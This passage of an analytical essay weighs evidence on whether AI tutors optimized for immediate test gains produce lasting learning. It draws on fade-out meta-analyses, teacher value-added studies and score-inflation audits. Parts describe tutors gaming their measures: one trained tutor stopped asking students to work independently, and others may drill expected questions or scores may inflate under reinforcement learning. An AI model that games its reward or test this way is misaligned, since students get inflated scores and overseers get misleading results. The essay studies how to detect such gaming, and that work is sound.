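The splits overlap, so nine out of twelve isn't a success rate that applies elsewhere. The last row is really a tie, and few of the programmes added school time or had broad aims. Still, a school that picked programmes with extra hours because of their end-of-programme results would probably have picked worse ones.

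One can also use the spread to estimate how often an early winner stays ahead. Even after allowing for the effect at the end, programmes' later effects differed by about 0.11 SD for reasons unrelated to its size. If this and the persistence rate both follow bell curves and vary independently, the chances for two unrelated programmes are roughly as follows:

| Effects at the end (SD) | Expected lead 6–12 months later (SD) | Chance that the early winner is still ahead |
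|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.10 | 0.18 | 82% |
| 0.40 and 0.25 | 0.07 | 64% |
| 0.22 and 0.20 | 0.01 | 52% |

These figures assume that both effects at the end are known exactly, which they never are. Choosing the early winner is always better than choosing at random, but hardly better when two vendors have similar results.

An early test should be more reliable for comparing two versions of one tutor, since they teach the same content to similar students. Suppose the versions' persistence rates vary with a standard deviation of 0.05, and nothing else affects their later ranking. A version that leads by 0.22 to 0.20 on the early test then has a 73% chance of staying ahead. The 0.05 is a guess, because nobody appears to have measured how much persistence varies between versions of a tutor. It would be too low if one version gave students much more recall practice.

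The link between early and later effects may also be partly due to chance differences between the groups. If a programme's group happened to contain stronger children than the control group, its effect would look too large both times, and the first result would seem to predict the second. Adjusting for earlier scores can reduce this problem, but some of the trials were very small.

### Why effects fade

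The cause of fade-out matters when choosing a tutor, because some causes would shrink every tutor's lead alike and others would favour one tutor over another.

Part of the fading could come from measuring effects in standard deviations. If children's scores spread out as they get older, a lead that stays the same in points becomes smaller in standard deviations. Converting to standard deviations couldn't change which of two tutors ranks higher on the same test, because it divides both effects by the same number.

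*On the mechanisms of intervention effect fade-out* (Dietrichson, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) checked this and other explanations against 677 effects from 42 studies of programmes for struggling students. All the effects were measured with standardized tests in mathematics or reading. Measurement problems explained only a small part of the fading. In an earlier version, *On the mechanisms of fadeout*, the explanations that failed at least one check included growing spread in scores, the way publishers link tests for different ages, and changes in which children took the later test.

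Forgetting would be the most worrying explanation for an optimizer, because in the laboratory it depended so heavily on the method of teaching. But Dietrichson and colleagues found evidence against it. Their results best fit explanations in which the treated children keep improving, but more slowly than the control group. If the treated children go from 66 points to 72 in the following year while the control group goes from 60 to 70, the lead shrinks from six points to two without anyone's score falling. (A rising score can still hide some forgetting, if children learn more than they lose.)

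Dietrichson and colleagues consider two reasons for the slower growth most plausible. One is that parents and schools do less for children who seem to be doing well. Something like this happened in Tennessee, where students who caught up with the help of Khan Academy left the remedial sessions. In that case, a tutor that gets more children over the threshold would also cause more of them to lose extra help, which would narrow its lead over a weaker tutor but probably not reverse it.

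The other reason is that children can't build on what the programme taught them. This could change how two tutors rank. If one teaches a trick for adding fractions and the other teaches why it works, their students might do equally well in June, but only the second tutor's students would find algebra easier the next year.

A popular theory in reading research predicts that a head start in the alphabet and phonics will disappear, because nearly every child eventually masters them, while an early advantage in vocabulary and comprehension will last, because those skills have no ceiling. Rosengarten, Hart and colleagues (2024), in *Using Meta-Analytic Data to Examine Fadeout and Persistence of Intervention Impacts*, tested the theory on 223 effects from 54 programmes and found no evidence for it. In some of their analyses, gains in the skills with a ceiling lasted slightly better.

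Rosengarten and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of family literacy programmes in which the pattern was the opposite of what the theory predicts. Effects on comprehension and vocabulary were at first slightly larger than effects on letters and sounds (0.51 SD versus 0.48), but ended up much smaller (0.09 versus 0.22). These are averages over different studies and measures, so the reversal may not be real. Either way, a developer who switched from testing phonics to testing comprehension in the hope of more lasting gains would have little evidence to support the change.

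### Catching up

If the two groups in a randomized trial have the same scores two years later, the treated children are where they would have been without the programme. When the programme was for children who were already behind, both groups are still behind. Bailey and colleagues therefore reject the more cheerful description many researchers give, that the treated children haven't lost anything and the others have caught up.

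Bailey and colleagues add that effects also fade in studies of adults, whose control groups have no particular reason to improve. Control groups also don't seem to catch up by benefiting from the programme, for instance by learning from treated classmates. In a meta-analysis of programmes that raised children's IQ scores, the treated groups' scores later fell and the control groups' did not rise. IQ tests compare children with others of the same age, so a falling score can mean slower growth rather than forgetting.

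Catching up matters when choosing between tutors that teach different things. Suppose one tutor teaches in March what the class will study in April, and another teaches something the school never covers. Other students may catch up with the first tutor's students by May, however well it taught, while the second tutor's students are more likely to keep their lead. If two tutors teach the same fractions to the same grade, their students go on to the same school lessons, so catching up gives little reason to expect the tutors' order to change.

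This explains why some researchers recommend teaching skills that are fundamental, that a programme can change, and that children wouldn't pick up otherwise. Watts and colleagues find the advice convincing in theory but note that researchers have struggled to identify such skills in advance.

Better schooling afterwards doesn't reliably make effects last, either. Johnson and Jackson found in 2019 that the benefits of Head Start, an American preschool programme for poor families, lasted better among children who went on to better-funded schools. But when Carneiro and colleagues randomly assigned children to classrooms throughout primary school, the benefit of a good teacher faded just as fast if the next year's teacher was also good. Bailey and colleagues point out that a good school may speed up fading, because it helps the children who are behind. A tutor's lasting effect therefore depends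 partly on the school, and a ranking of tutors from one district may not hold in another.

### Why the two kinds of evidence disagree

The laboratory experiments show that an early test can pick the wrong method, while the trials show that the early result is the best predictor of the later one. Both can be true, partly because the early tests in the trials came much later than those in the laboratory. Roediger and Karpicke's early test came five minutes after students finished with the passage. The programmes in the meta-analysis lasted more than seven months on average, so if they taught new material at a steady pace, a typical lesson was three or four months old by the end-of-programme test. In the experiment with the two passages, the order of the methods had already reversed after two days. A programme that relied on rereading would therefore have lost its advantage long before the early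 test of a seven-month trial.

The amount of practice after the lesson also differs. The undergraduates had no reason to think about sea otters again, so what they remembered depended almost entirely on how they had studied. A child who has learned to read or add fractions will keep practising at school, whoever taught her. That practice limits forgetting and probably evens out some of the differences between teaching methods. AI tutoring can resemble either case. The students in Taipei may not have used Python again after their course. If they didn't, what they remembered would depend mostly on how the tutor had taught them.

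The comparisons also differ. Psychologists chose rereading and recall because they expected their results to diverge. The trials compared many kinds of programme with a control group, and the effects ranged from none to very large. Across so wide a range, the size of the first effect is bound to predict later effects to some degree, even if it doesn't help separate programmes with similar first effects. And none of the twelve features covered how children practised, so the finding that the features explain little of the variation in persistence doesn't show that methods of practice don't matter. Differences in practice may even account for some of the unexplained variation.

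The meta-analyses therefore support some uses of measured gains much better than others. When a district chooses between tutors after a full school year and the difference is large, its situation is much like that of the researchers in these trials, and the early result is a reasonable guide. The evidence is far weaker for choosing by a test at the end of a single lesson, as in the Harvard trial, or for choosing between two vendors whose results are close.

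The evidence gives the least support to training a chatbot on a test given minutes after the conversation, as Macina and colleagues did. Their simulated student can't forget, so delaying its test wouldn't have revealed a difference in retention. The persistence rate of 0.46 also comes from programmes that nobody had trained to maximize the first score. A training procedure rewarded for what students remembered after five minutes would choose reading the passage four times from Roediger and Karpicke's three ways of studying.

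## Do score gains predict adult outcomes?

Parents and schools value a child's lasting knowledge of fractions mostly for what it leads to. The last condition for optimizing tutors on learning gains is therefore that larger gains predict outcomes people value for their own sake, such as further study or earnings. No study appears to have followed an AI tutor's students into adulthood, so the evidence comes from studies of teachers, preschools and other programmes for children.

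### Teachers, college and earnings

The most encouraging results come from New York City. Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2013), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers II*, linked the school records of about a million children to tax records. They compared students whose teachers had different value-added, after adjusting for earlier scores and other facts about their classes. An unusually able class could raise its teacher's estimated value-added and also earn more as adults, so the researchers estimated each teacher's value-added from the classes she taught in other years.

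Having a teacher 1 SD better than average for one year between grades 4 and 8 raised a student's chance of being in college at age 20 by 0.82 percentage points, from an average of 37%. It also raised earnings at age 28 by about 1.3%. If the percentage gain in earnings stays the same throughout a career, it is worth about $39,000 per student, or about $7,000 when discounted to age 12.

Chetty and colleagues found that a teacher 1 SD better than average raises students' test scores by 0.13 SD and their earnings at 28 by about 1.3%. The effect on scores faded fast, but the effect on earnings was close to what the original score gain would predict. Students who score 1 SD higher than otherwise similar classmates earn about 12% more at 28, so a gain of 0.13 SD predicts about 1.6% more.

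Among elementary school teachers, a gain in English scores improved the quality of the colleges that students later attended 2.3 times as much as an equal gain in mathematics scores. The measure of college quality was how much a college's former students earned. But teachers find it harder to raise scores in English, so a company that assigns its engineers to wherever scores rise fastest would tend to pick the less valuable subject.

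The link between score gains and adult outcomes was also weak for teachers in the top 1% of value-added, who had very little effect on their students' later lives. Chetty and colleagues excluded them because their classes' scores tended to jump and then collapse the following year, a pattern that earlier research had connected with cheating. The pattern appeared even though little depended on the scores in this district. Including these teachers lowers the estimated long-term effects by 10% to 30%. Training an AI tutor to produce the largest possible score gains would favor results in this same extreme range.

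Even earnings can be a misleading measure if researchers check them too early. In their first years after school, students who'd had better teachers earned less than others, because more of them were still studying. They began to earn more than the others at 23, and the gap was still growing at 28.

### How much depends on the controls

Chetty and colleagues also used the method described earlier that relies on teachers changing schools or grades. It gave almost the same result for college attendance, 0.86 percentage points. Its estimate for earnings was too imprecise to be useful, because the data were compatible with anything from a loss of $581 a year to a gain of $665. The earnings result therefore rests entirely on comparing classes and on assuming that the adjustments removed any relevant differences between their students.

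Rothstein doubts that assumption. Chetty and colleagues used students' characteristics to adjust the later outcomes, but did not adjust teachers' value-added in the same way. If teachers with high value-added tend to get children from richer homes, some of the homes' influence will look like the teachers'. In North Carolina such teachers did have fewer students on free school lunches. His data didn't include college attendance or earnings, so he used high-school records:

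| Effect of a teacher 1 SD better than average | Chetty and colleagues' class comparison | With controls for each teacher's students | Staff changes, with a control for earlier scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduating from high school (percentage points) | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Planning to attend college (percentage points) | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Planning to attend a four-year college (percentage points) | 1.35 | 0.73 | 0.09 |
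| Class rank (percentile points) | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.16 |

None of the results in the last column is statistically significant, and Rothstein concludes that there is no strong basis for claims about long-run effects. That seems fair for the $39,000 figure, but it doesn't show that the effects are zero. The estimate of 0.41 for college plans has a margin of error of about 0.47, so the true figure could be zero or larger than the original 0.60. Adjusting for home background may also remove some of the effect of good teaching, because, as Rothstein allows, well-informed parents might seek out the teachers who do most for a child's future. The effects are probably positive but smaller than Chetty and colleagues estimated.

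### Later courses at the Air Force Academy

The United States Air Force Academy randomly assigns students to professors in required courses, so sorting isn't a concern there. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, used this random assignment to study introductory calculus. Every professor followed the same syllabus and gave the same exam. Each graded one question for all the students, so none could raise their own class's scores by marking generously. Students then had to take further mathematics and engineering courses, however badly they had done in calculus.

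Students whose calculus professor was 1 SD better than average scored 0.05 SD higher in calculus, and those whose professor was 1 SD better at preparing students for later courses scored higher in those courses by the same amount. But these weren't the same professors. The professor who ranked last for later courses ranked seventh for calculus results and sixth in student evaluations. Students of senior professors did worse in calculus than students of junior instructors, but better in later courses.

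The correlation of −0.68 that Carrell and West report between professors' ranks on the two measures probably overstates how strongly better calculus results went with worse preparation for later courses. It compares estimates for individual professors, each of which contains a good deal of chance. The variances and covariance in their main model imply a correlation of only about −0.15, and the covariance isn't statistically different from zero. The safer conclusion is that calculus results were no useful guide to which professors prepared students well, which makes them a poor basis for choosing teachers.

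Explanations for why the two measures diverged are speculative. Carrell and West point out that professors saw the exam in advance, so they could choose how to divide their time between material that would raise marks and material that would have lasting value. Less experienced instructors may have kept closer to what the exam covered. Developers who know the post-test face the same choice when they build a tutor, and rewarding the tutor for post-test scores favors material that raises those scores over material that lasts.

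### Splitting a gain into two parts

New York's teachers and the Air Force's professors would be easier to reconcile if score gains contained one ingredient that matters later and another that doesn't. Gilraine and Pope (2020), in *Making Teaching Last*, tried to separate them, using records of roughly 550,000 students in grades 3 to 5 of a large urban district. They divided each teacher's value-added into

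$$\mu = \mu^L + \mu^S$$

where μᴸ is the part that still shows in her students' scores a year later, after allowing for their next teacher, and μˢ is the part that has gone by then.

Short-lived gains made up about 60% of ordinary value-added and lasting gains about 40%. Students whose elementary teachers were good at producing lasting gains were more likely to graduate from high school and had better grades, fewer absences and higher scores on later tests. Students whose teachers were good at producing short-lived gains did no better than anyone else. Teachers who produced more of one kind of gain tended to produce less of the other.

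This is evidence for measuring gains, but against measuring them straight away. If a district dismissed the 5% of teachers with the lowest ordinary value-added, more than 70% of them would have kept their jobs under the long-run measure. With perfect knowledge of both measures, choosing by the long-run one would at least double the benefit to students. But the long-run measure uses next year's scores, which are a noisier measure of this year's teacher. With three years of real data, the improvement is much smaller but still worthwhile, as the policy produces about 1.2 extra high-school graduates over ten years using the long-run measure, against 1.0 using the ordinary one.

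Test scores may also miss some of what good teachers do. Gilraine and Pope cite Jackson (2018), among others, for the finding that teachers' effects on behaviour predict whether students finish high school, go to college or commit crimes better than their effects on test scores do. The measures of behaviour include absences, suspensions, course grades and whether a student moves up a grade on time. But in Gilraine and Pope's own data, the lasting part of test-score gains predicted high-school outcomes far better than effects on behaviour did. Teachers who produced lasting gains also tended to improve behaviour, so a later test may capture some of what the behaviour measures do.

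### Twenty-nine programmes followed into adulthood

Adult outcomes can improve without a gain in test scores. Boston gave some of its preschool places by lottery, and Gray-Lobe and colleagues found in 2023 that the winners were more likely to go to college than the losers, although they had done no better on tests in elementary school.

In *Childhood Interventions and Life Course Development*, Hart, Bailey and colleagues (2025) examined how common such patterns are. They looked for every American randomized trial of a children's programme that had measured both immediate effects and effects in adulthood. They found 29 programmes in 25 studies, with 179 immediate effects and 497 adult ones. The programmes began between 1963 and 2013 and lasted about two years on average. Researchers measured the adult outcomes an average of 14 years after the programmes ended.

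Hart and colleagues averaged the results within each programme and found effects of 0.14 SD when the programmes ended, 0.07 SD six to twelve months later, 0.06 SD after one to two years and 0.04 SD in adulthood. The adult figure is 0.11 SD if every outcome is counted separately. An effect of 0.05 SD is equivalent to raising college enrolment by about three percentage points, so 0.04 SD can easily be worth paying for. On average, effects shrank within a year and then stayed roughly the same size, rather than vanishing and reappearing as they did in Boston.

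To see whether programmes with larger immediate effects also had larger adult ones, Hart and colleagues fitted a line:

$$\text{adult effect} = 0.03 + 0.13 \times \text{effect at the end}$$

They conclude that about three quarters of the average adult effect (0.03 out of 0.04) comes from something other than the skills measured at the end. For choosing between programmes, though, only the slope matters, as with the persistence rate. A slope of 0.13 is small, and it is also very uncertain:

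| What predicts the adult effect | Slope | P value |
|---|---|---|
| Effect at the end of the programme | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| The same, leaving out Perry Preschool | 0.04 | 0.68 |
| The same, leaving out Higher Achievement | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Effect 6–12 months later (18 programmes) | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Effect 1–2 years later (13 programmes) | 0.94 | 0.02 |

Perry, a preschool programme from the 1960s, had both the largest immediate effect and the largest adult effect. Higher Achievement prepared able middle-school students to apply to selective high schools. Dropping either programme changes the slope so much that 29 programmes are too few to establish it. Chance errors in the immediate effects probably also flatten the line, since some trials were very small (the smallest had 33 children).

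The last two rows fit Gilraine and Pope's finding that the gains that matter are those that last a year, but these results are less reliable than their P values suggest. Hart and colleagues repeated the analysis using only skills that researchers had tested in the same way each time. The slope for effects after one to two years was still 0.71, but it came from eight programmes and wasn't significant. The slope for effects after six to twelve months fell to about zero.

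Most of these programmes also have little in common with a mathematics tutor. All but two aimed to improve social and emotional skills, only one targeted cognitive skills alone, and about three quarters of the immediate measures were social-emotional. The adult outcomes concerned drug and alcohol use (28%) more often than education (23%) or employment (10%). Effects on cognitive skills predicted adult effects somewhat better (slope 0.16) than effects on social-emotional skills did (slope −0.06), though the difference could be due to chance. Across the 12 programmes that reported high-school graduation, immediate effects predicted effects on graduation with a slope of 0.36 (P = 0.10). The link may therefore be stronger than the headline figure when both the tutoring and the outcome are academic.

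A small early gain could lead to a lasting benefit by giving a child access to better schooling. Hart and colleagues give the example of charter middle schools that try to get students into better high schools, where the benefit can continue even if the original gain fades. A tutor could do the same by getting a child into an advanced class. But if the class has a fixed number of places, another child loses a place, and a trial that compares the tutored children with the rest would count that loss as part of the tutor's benefit.

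### The dispute over school choice

School-choice researchers have argued more heatedly about the same question. Hitt, McShane and Wolf reviewed the evidence for the American Enterprise Institute and concluded that a programme's effect on test scores is a weak predictor of its effect on later outcomes. Michael Petrilli, president of the Fordham Institute, replied in a five-part series. A rejoinder from the Cato Institute, which opposes regulating schools by their test scores, gives both sides' figures. In the original review, effects on high-school graduation failed to match effects on mathematics scores 61% of the time and effects on reading scores 50% of the time. Petrilli put these figures at 35% and 27%.

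Much of the difference comes from how each defines a match. The original review treated statistically insignificant results as no effect, while Petrilli asked only whether both effects pointed in the same direction. The Cato critic says no serious social scientist would call Petrilli's approach reasonable.

Neither count can show whether score gains predict adult outcomes. Suppose every programme raises both scores and graduation, and each study has a 50% chance of detecting each effect. Then half the studies will find a significant effect on only one outcome, so the original review's 50% and 61% wouldn't be surprising even if the true effects always agreed. Suppose instead that 80% of effects on each outcome are positive and the two are unrelated. Their directions will differ only 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), so Petrilli's figures wouldn't be surprising even if scores predicted nothing.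 Fitting a line to the effect sizes, as Hart and colleagues did, uses the evidence much better.

Petrilli also dropped more than a third of the studies, including those of vocational schools, because such schools can help students graduate while spending less time on tested skills. The critic replies that this is exactly why those studies should be included. The critic is right when a district is comparing all its schools, since ranking them by test scores might lead it to close a good vocational school. But Petrilli is right to exclude those studies when the decision is which of two tutors to buy and both teach fractions to ten-year-olds, because the tutors differ much less in their aims.

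### When schools were under pressure

Most of these results come from places where teachers had little to gain from raising scores. Texas in the 1990s is an exception, because the state rated its high schools partly on how many students passed its test. *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings* (Deming et al., 2016) followed the students into their twenties. Schools in danger of the lowest rating raised their test scores, and their students were later more likely to attend college and complete a four-year degree, and earned more at age 25.

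Schools that were close to earning a higher rating produced no such benefit overall, and their low-scoring students ended up with less education and lower earnings. These schools placed more low-scoring students in special education, where their results didn't count towards the rating. So pressure to raise scores on the same test, in the same state, helped some students for years and harmed others, depending on how their schools responded. A tutoring company could also improve its results by leaving out weak students, if it is able to drop them.

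### What a larger gain is worth

Defenders of optimizing on gains can point to similar estimates from two very different bodies of evidence. In New York, a score gain of 0.13 SD went with 0.82 percentage points more college attendance, or about 6 points for each full SD. Converted to standard deviations, that is a slope of about 0.13, the same as in the 29 programmes. The exact match is luck, given how uncertain both figures are and that Rothstein's controls would lower the first. But if the slope is roughly right, a tutor whose students gain 0.10 SD more than another's should send about 0.6 percentage points more of them to college, or 6,000 more people for every million students. That is a good reason to prefer the first tutor if the two are otherwise alike.

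Critics can reply that a small harm could cancel an advantage this small. If the tutor produces its extra 0.10 SD by making students a little less willing to work alone, and that lowers their college attendance by one percentage point, they would have been better off with the other tutor. The evidence on the Air Force professors and the top 1% of New York teachers suggests that such a tradeoff is most likely when the immediate gains are largest.

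A company couldn't find out from its own students which side was right. With a slope of 0.13, a lead of 0.10 SD in scores would predict an adult difference of only 0.013 SD. Detecting that reliably would take about 93,000 students in each group. The company would also have to wait until they grew up, and by then it would have replaced both tutors many times.

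## Better tests to train and select tutors on

A company that can't follow its students into adulthood can still use a better test than one that repeats the problems the tutor taught minutes earlier.

### Testing without help, on unfamiliar problems

The simplest improvement is to take the chatbot away during the test. In Turkey, this showed that GPT Base had raised practice scores but lowered exam scores. The main drawback is that the test must be supervised, which takes lesson time and an adult who can see the screens, since a student at home can open another chatbot.

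Taking the chatbot away during the test doesn't stop a tutor from drilling the questions it expects. Macina and colleagues hid the tutor's words from their simulated student and changed only the numbers or story of the test problem. *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* (Koretz and Béguin, 2010) cites research on GRE questions that suggests such changes are too small. Test-takers generally found a close copy of a question easier than one with the same mathematics in a different style. A gain on close copies may therefore partly reflect familiarity with the style.

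A transfer test measures whether students can apply what they learned to a different kind of problem. If a tutor has taught ratios using recipes, the test might ask about the scale of a map. Fewer students will improve on such questions, so the test needs more students to detect an effect, and teachers may disagree about how far students should be able to transfer what they learned. Once map questions have appeared in two tests, developers can also have the tutor drill them, and they no longer test transfer. Whoever writes the test therefore needs to see the problems that students practised.

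### Waiting before the test

In Roediger and Karpicke's experiments, rereading looked better than recall on a test given five minutes later, but recall did better on a delayed test. The main drawback of delayed tests is that they need more students, because effects shrink over time while the spread of students' scores doesn't.

To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.15 SD, the size of the one in Taipei, a trial with two equal groups needs about 700 students per group. If the effect has faded to 0.05 SD by the time of the test, the trial needs about 6,300 per group. The number of students needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so an effect a third as large takes nine times as many students to detect.

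Students' earlier scores reduce both figures. Researchers can use them to predict each student's later score and then compare only what the prediction misses, which varies less than the scores themselves. If earlier and later scores have a correlation of ρ, the number of students per group becomes

$$n = \frac{15.7\,(1-\rho^2)}{d^2}$$

| Effect at the time of the test | Without earlier scores | Correlation of 0.6 | Correlation of 0.8 |
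|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 SD | 700 | 450 | 250 |
| 0.05 SD | 6,300 | 4,000 | 2,300 |

Test scores are usually less correlated when the tests are further apart in time, so the saving will tend to be smaller for the delayed test. The figures also assume that researchers randomly assign individual students and that everyone takes the test. If a fifth of the students have left or are absent when the test is given, a trial that needs 6,300 students per group has to start with about 7,900.

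With too few students, waiting can even lead a company to choose a worse tutor, because the differences between tutors shrink while the error in measuring them stays the same. Take the earlier example of 20 tutors whose immediate effects have a standard deviation of 0.05 SD, and suppose they keep 46% of those effects on average. Their lasting effects also differ for reasons unrelated to the immediate ones, such as how much recall practice each tutor sets. The table shows the winner's average lead in lasting effect, in SD, when these other differences have a standard deviation of 0.01 or 0.03:

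| Students per tutor | Chosen by an immediate test | Chosen by a delayed test (other differences 0.01) | Chosen by a delayed test (other differences 0.03) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.030 | 0.021 | 0.043 |
| 1,600 | 0.038 | 0.033 | 0.059 |
| 10,000 | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.068 |

When tutors' effects last about equally well, a company needs about 10,000 students per tutor before waiting is better. When they differ a lot in how well they last, waiting is better even with 400 students per tutor. Tutors that differ only in the wording of a hint are probably closer to the first case, and products from two vendors closer to the second, but this is a guess.

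Delayed tests are also impractical at present as a reward for training chatbots, because simulated students don't forget and waiting to test real ones would delay every update by months. These tests are better suited to choosing between finished versions.

A vendor that knows the date of a three-month test can arrange a revision session the evening before, which effectively makes it a next-day test. Keeping the date secret would help, as would ending students' access to the tutor when the three months begin.

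### Learning the next topic without the tutor

John Bransford and Daniel Schwartz argued in *Rethinking Transfer* (1999) that even transfer tests are too narrow. Students take them without books, examples or feedback, whereas people who meet a new kind of problem outside school can usually look something up. Bransford and Schwartz proposed testing how well earlier teaching prepared people to learn something new, which they called preparation for future learning.

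Schwartz and Taylor Martin tried this with ninth-graders in *Inventing to Prepare for Future Learning* (2004). Some students tried to invent a way of comparing results on different scales, such as a high jump and a long jump. Others learned a procedure and practised it. Everyone later took a test with a new problem of this kind, but only half the tests included a worked example that students could learn from. The students who had tried to invent a method did better on the tests with the example. The two groups did equally well on the tests without it, so an ordinary transfer test, which has no such example, would not have shown the advantage.

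To compare two fractions tutors in this way, a school could give both tutors' students the same lesson on ratios, without AI, and then test them on ratios. This would help catch a tutor that has stopped asking students to work independently, as Macina and colleagues' tutor did during training. A student who relies on the tutor to ask the next question should learn less from a lesson without those questions.

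This approach requires an extra lesson as well as a test. The scores will also reflect both what students learned from the lesson and what they already knew about ratios. To separate the two, researchers have to withhold the lesson from half of each group, as Schwartz and Martin did with their worked example. Detecting a difference between the groups in how much the lesson helped then takes about four times as many students as detecting an equally large difference in their scores.

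A developer could also beat this test by having the tutor teach some ratios in advance. The best defence is to choose the next topic at random once the developer can no longer change the tutor.

### Fresh questions among the predictable ones

Each of these tests can lose its value once developers know what to expect, so it's useful to be able to detect this. The audits of American schools used a second test, but Koretz and Béguin note that a suitable one often doesn't exist, usually has a different scale, and may not get students' full effort. They propose a *self-monitoring assessment*, a single test that mixes predictable questions with fresh ones. If students do much better on the predictable questions than their knowledge warrants, their scores are probably inflated.

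The fresh questions can cover material that students should know but the test usually leaves out, or they can cover the usual material in an unusual way. Questions on Pythagoras' theorem, for instance, generally have whole-number answers, and one American test-preparation book advised students to memorize the common ratios, 3:4:5 and 5:12:13. *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (Koretz, Jennings and colleagues, 2016) suggests a question that allows a calculator and has an answer that isn't a whole number. A student who has learned only the ratios will probably get it wrong.

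The difficulty is that fresh questions may simply be harder. Suppose students get 70% of the predictable questions right and 60% of the fresh ones. That gap could be inflation, or it could have been there before anyone prepared for the test. Koretz and Béguin describe five designs that deal with this in different ways:

| Design | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Include the fresh questions from the first year | Shows how hard they are before anyone has coached students | Nobody yet knows which patterns teachers will exploit, and coaches may spot the fresh questions |
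| Include several sets in the first year, then rotate them | Makes coaching on any one set less useful | Requires more questions, and still has to guess the patterns |
| Add fresh questions after a few years | Can target patterns that teachers really use | Can't show how much scores had already risen through inflation |
| Include some at the start and add more later | Links the later questions to the original scale | Takes up more of the test |
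| Try both kinds on students elsewhere, who have no stake in the test | Can be done at any time | Is expensive, and those students may not try hard |

They also consider making the whole test unpredictable, but think this is impractical because it would require many questions and make it difficult to compare scores from one year to the next.

New York State was a good place to try the idea because its scores were clearly inflated. In the first three years of its eighth-grade mathematics test, the average score rose nearly seven times as much as the state's NAEP score over a similar period. Koretz and colleagues ran three pilot studies in grades 4, 7 and 8. In one, they added six new questions to a separate trial test. In another, they added up to four to each version of the real test. In the third, they used questions the state had introduced on material it hadn't tested before.

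They had no measure of how hard the fresh questions would have been without coaching, so they looked at whether the gap was larger for students likely to have had more coaching. They focused on students who had scored just below the pass mark the year before, since schools gain most from getting them over it. In grade 4, the gap was significantly larger for these students in all seven versions of the test that gave usable results. Both usable versions in grade 7 showed the same pattern. In grade 8 the results were inconsistent, and one version showed practically no difference.

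The fourth-grade results are good evidence that the method can work, but weaker evidence about how much inflation it would catch. There were so few fresh questions that they gave a very unreliable measure of each student's gap, and the researchers had to set many versions aside. In one grade 8 study, the state may already have made the rest of the test so unpredictable that the fresh questions no longer stood out. Students just below the pass mark also differ from other students in ability, which could explain some of the pattern.

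### Question pools that training never touches

A tutor developer could do the same thing more easily than a state. It would keep some questions out of the tutor's training, its practice exercises and every earlier test, and then mix them with familiar questions in a randomized trial. The control group solves the problem of difficulty, because it shows how much harder the fresh questions are for students who didn't use the tutor:

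| | Familiar questions | Fresh questions |
|---|---|---|
| Tutored students | 72% | 58% |
| Control group | 60% | 54% |
| Tutor's effect | 12 points | 4 points |

In this invented example, the control group scores six points lower on the fresh questions than on the familiar ones. The tutor raises scores by 12 points on the familiar questions and four on the fresh ones, so eight of the 12 points don't carry over. Those eight points are probably inflation if the fresh questions test the same skills in a different style. If they test other skills, some of the eight points may be real learning, concentrated on the skills that the familiar questions test. A developer needs both kinds of fresh question to tell inflation from real learning, and can include more than four or six of them by giving different students different questions.

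Developers could also use fresh questions during reinforcement learning. If the simulated student's gain keeps rising on the questions in the reward but has stopped rising on the fresh ones, further training is probably teaching the tutor about the test. The developer can stop there, but that uses the fresh questions to choose a version of the tutor, so a fair final check requires a third set.

Most held-out pools of questions lose their value even when nobody cheats, because each time a developer looks at the result and changes the tutor, the tutor fits the pool a little better. Questions can also leak when students paste them into the chatbot after a test, or when they appear online and end up in the training data of the language model behind the tutor. Developers therefore have to regularly retire questions and write new ones, which is a continuing expense.

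### Who should hold the test

A self-monitoring test can make a developer's results look worse but can hardly make them look better. Koretz and Béguin see this as a political barrier to using such tests in schools, where everyone wants scores to rise, and suggest that an independent third party with no stake in the gains may be the remedy. The argument applies at least as strongly to a company whose sales depend on those gains.

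Evidence from England suggests that vendors' claims need checking. A government-funded pilot there found that many companies made claims about their products' effects, most of them "impossible to substantiate" (Lucas, 2026, *Evidence of ed tech impact often 'insufficient'*). An independent body would write the fresh questions, decide when to give the test and keep the questions away from developers. It should also publish its method and its retired questions, because otherwise vendors and schools would have as little chance of finding a mistake as Houston's teachers did.

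England already has part of this arrangement. The Education Endowment Foundation, a charity that pays for trials in English schools, commissioned a randomized trial of Maths-Whizz, an adaptive mathematics tutor. *Evaluation of Whizz Education* (Aston, Sahasranaman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which the tutor's maker did not run.

An independent body can also set pass-or-fail conditions that a tutor has to meet whatever its score. If errors only lower a tutor's score, a large enough gain can make up for them. A tutor that teaches false mathematics to one student in fifty shouldn't be able to offset this by drilling the other forty-nine. The Education Endowment Foundation similarly labels a programme promising only if it has secure evidence of a positive effect, is available to schools and is good value for money. Only about 10% of the programmes evaluated qualify.

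Conditions give a developer no reason to do better than the minimum, so they work best for things a tutor should never do and less well for aims such as curiosity, where more is better.

### What developers and governments plan to measure

OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes a randomized trial of study mode, a version of ChatGPT that guides students rather than just giving them answers. More than 300 college students prepared for exams in sessions of about 40 minutes. Those who used study mode scored roughly 15% higher in microeconomics than those who used ordinary online resources, but there was no clear difference in neuroscience. OpenAI concluded that tests over such short periods miss how AI affects learning over time, including whether it improves recall but reduces persistence or motivation.

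OpenAI is developing the Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite with the University of Tartu in Estonia and a research group at Stanford. Its software finds and grades moments of learning in students' conversations with ChatGPT, then tracks how each student's persistence, planning and recall change. The suite also includes established tests of memory, creativity and critical thinking, and can add exam results where schools provide them. Researchers are studying it with nearly 20,000 Estonian students aged 16 to 18 over several months. A study with two randomly assigned groups of 10,000 could reliably detect a difference of about 0.04 standard deviations.

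The long period and the outside partners are improvements. But much of the suite grades what students do while they are using ChatGPT, so it could reward a tutor for conversations that look like learning. This matters because OpenAI also wants to use the results to improve its models. Durham University's *OpenAI says AI is good for learning* is sceptical of a company inventing a new measure for its own product. That scepticism is reasonable because effects tend to be much larger on tests that developers write themselves, though it wouldn't apply to exam results from schools. OpenAI calls the research so far "early and mixed" in *A consequential moment for AI and education*.

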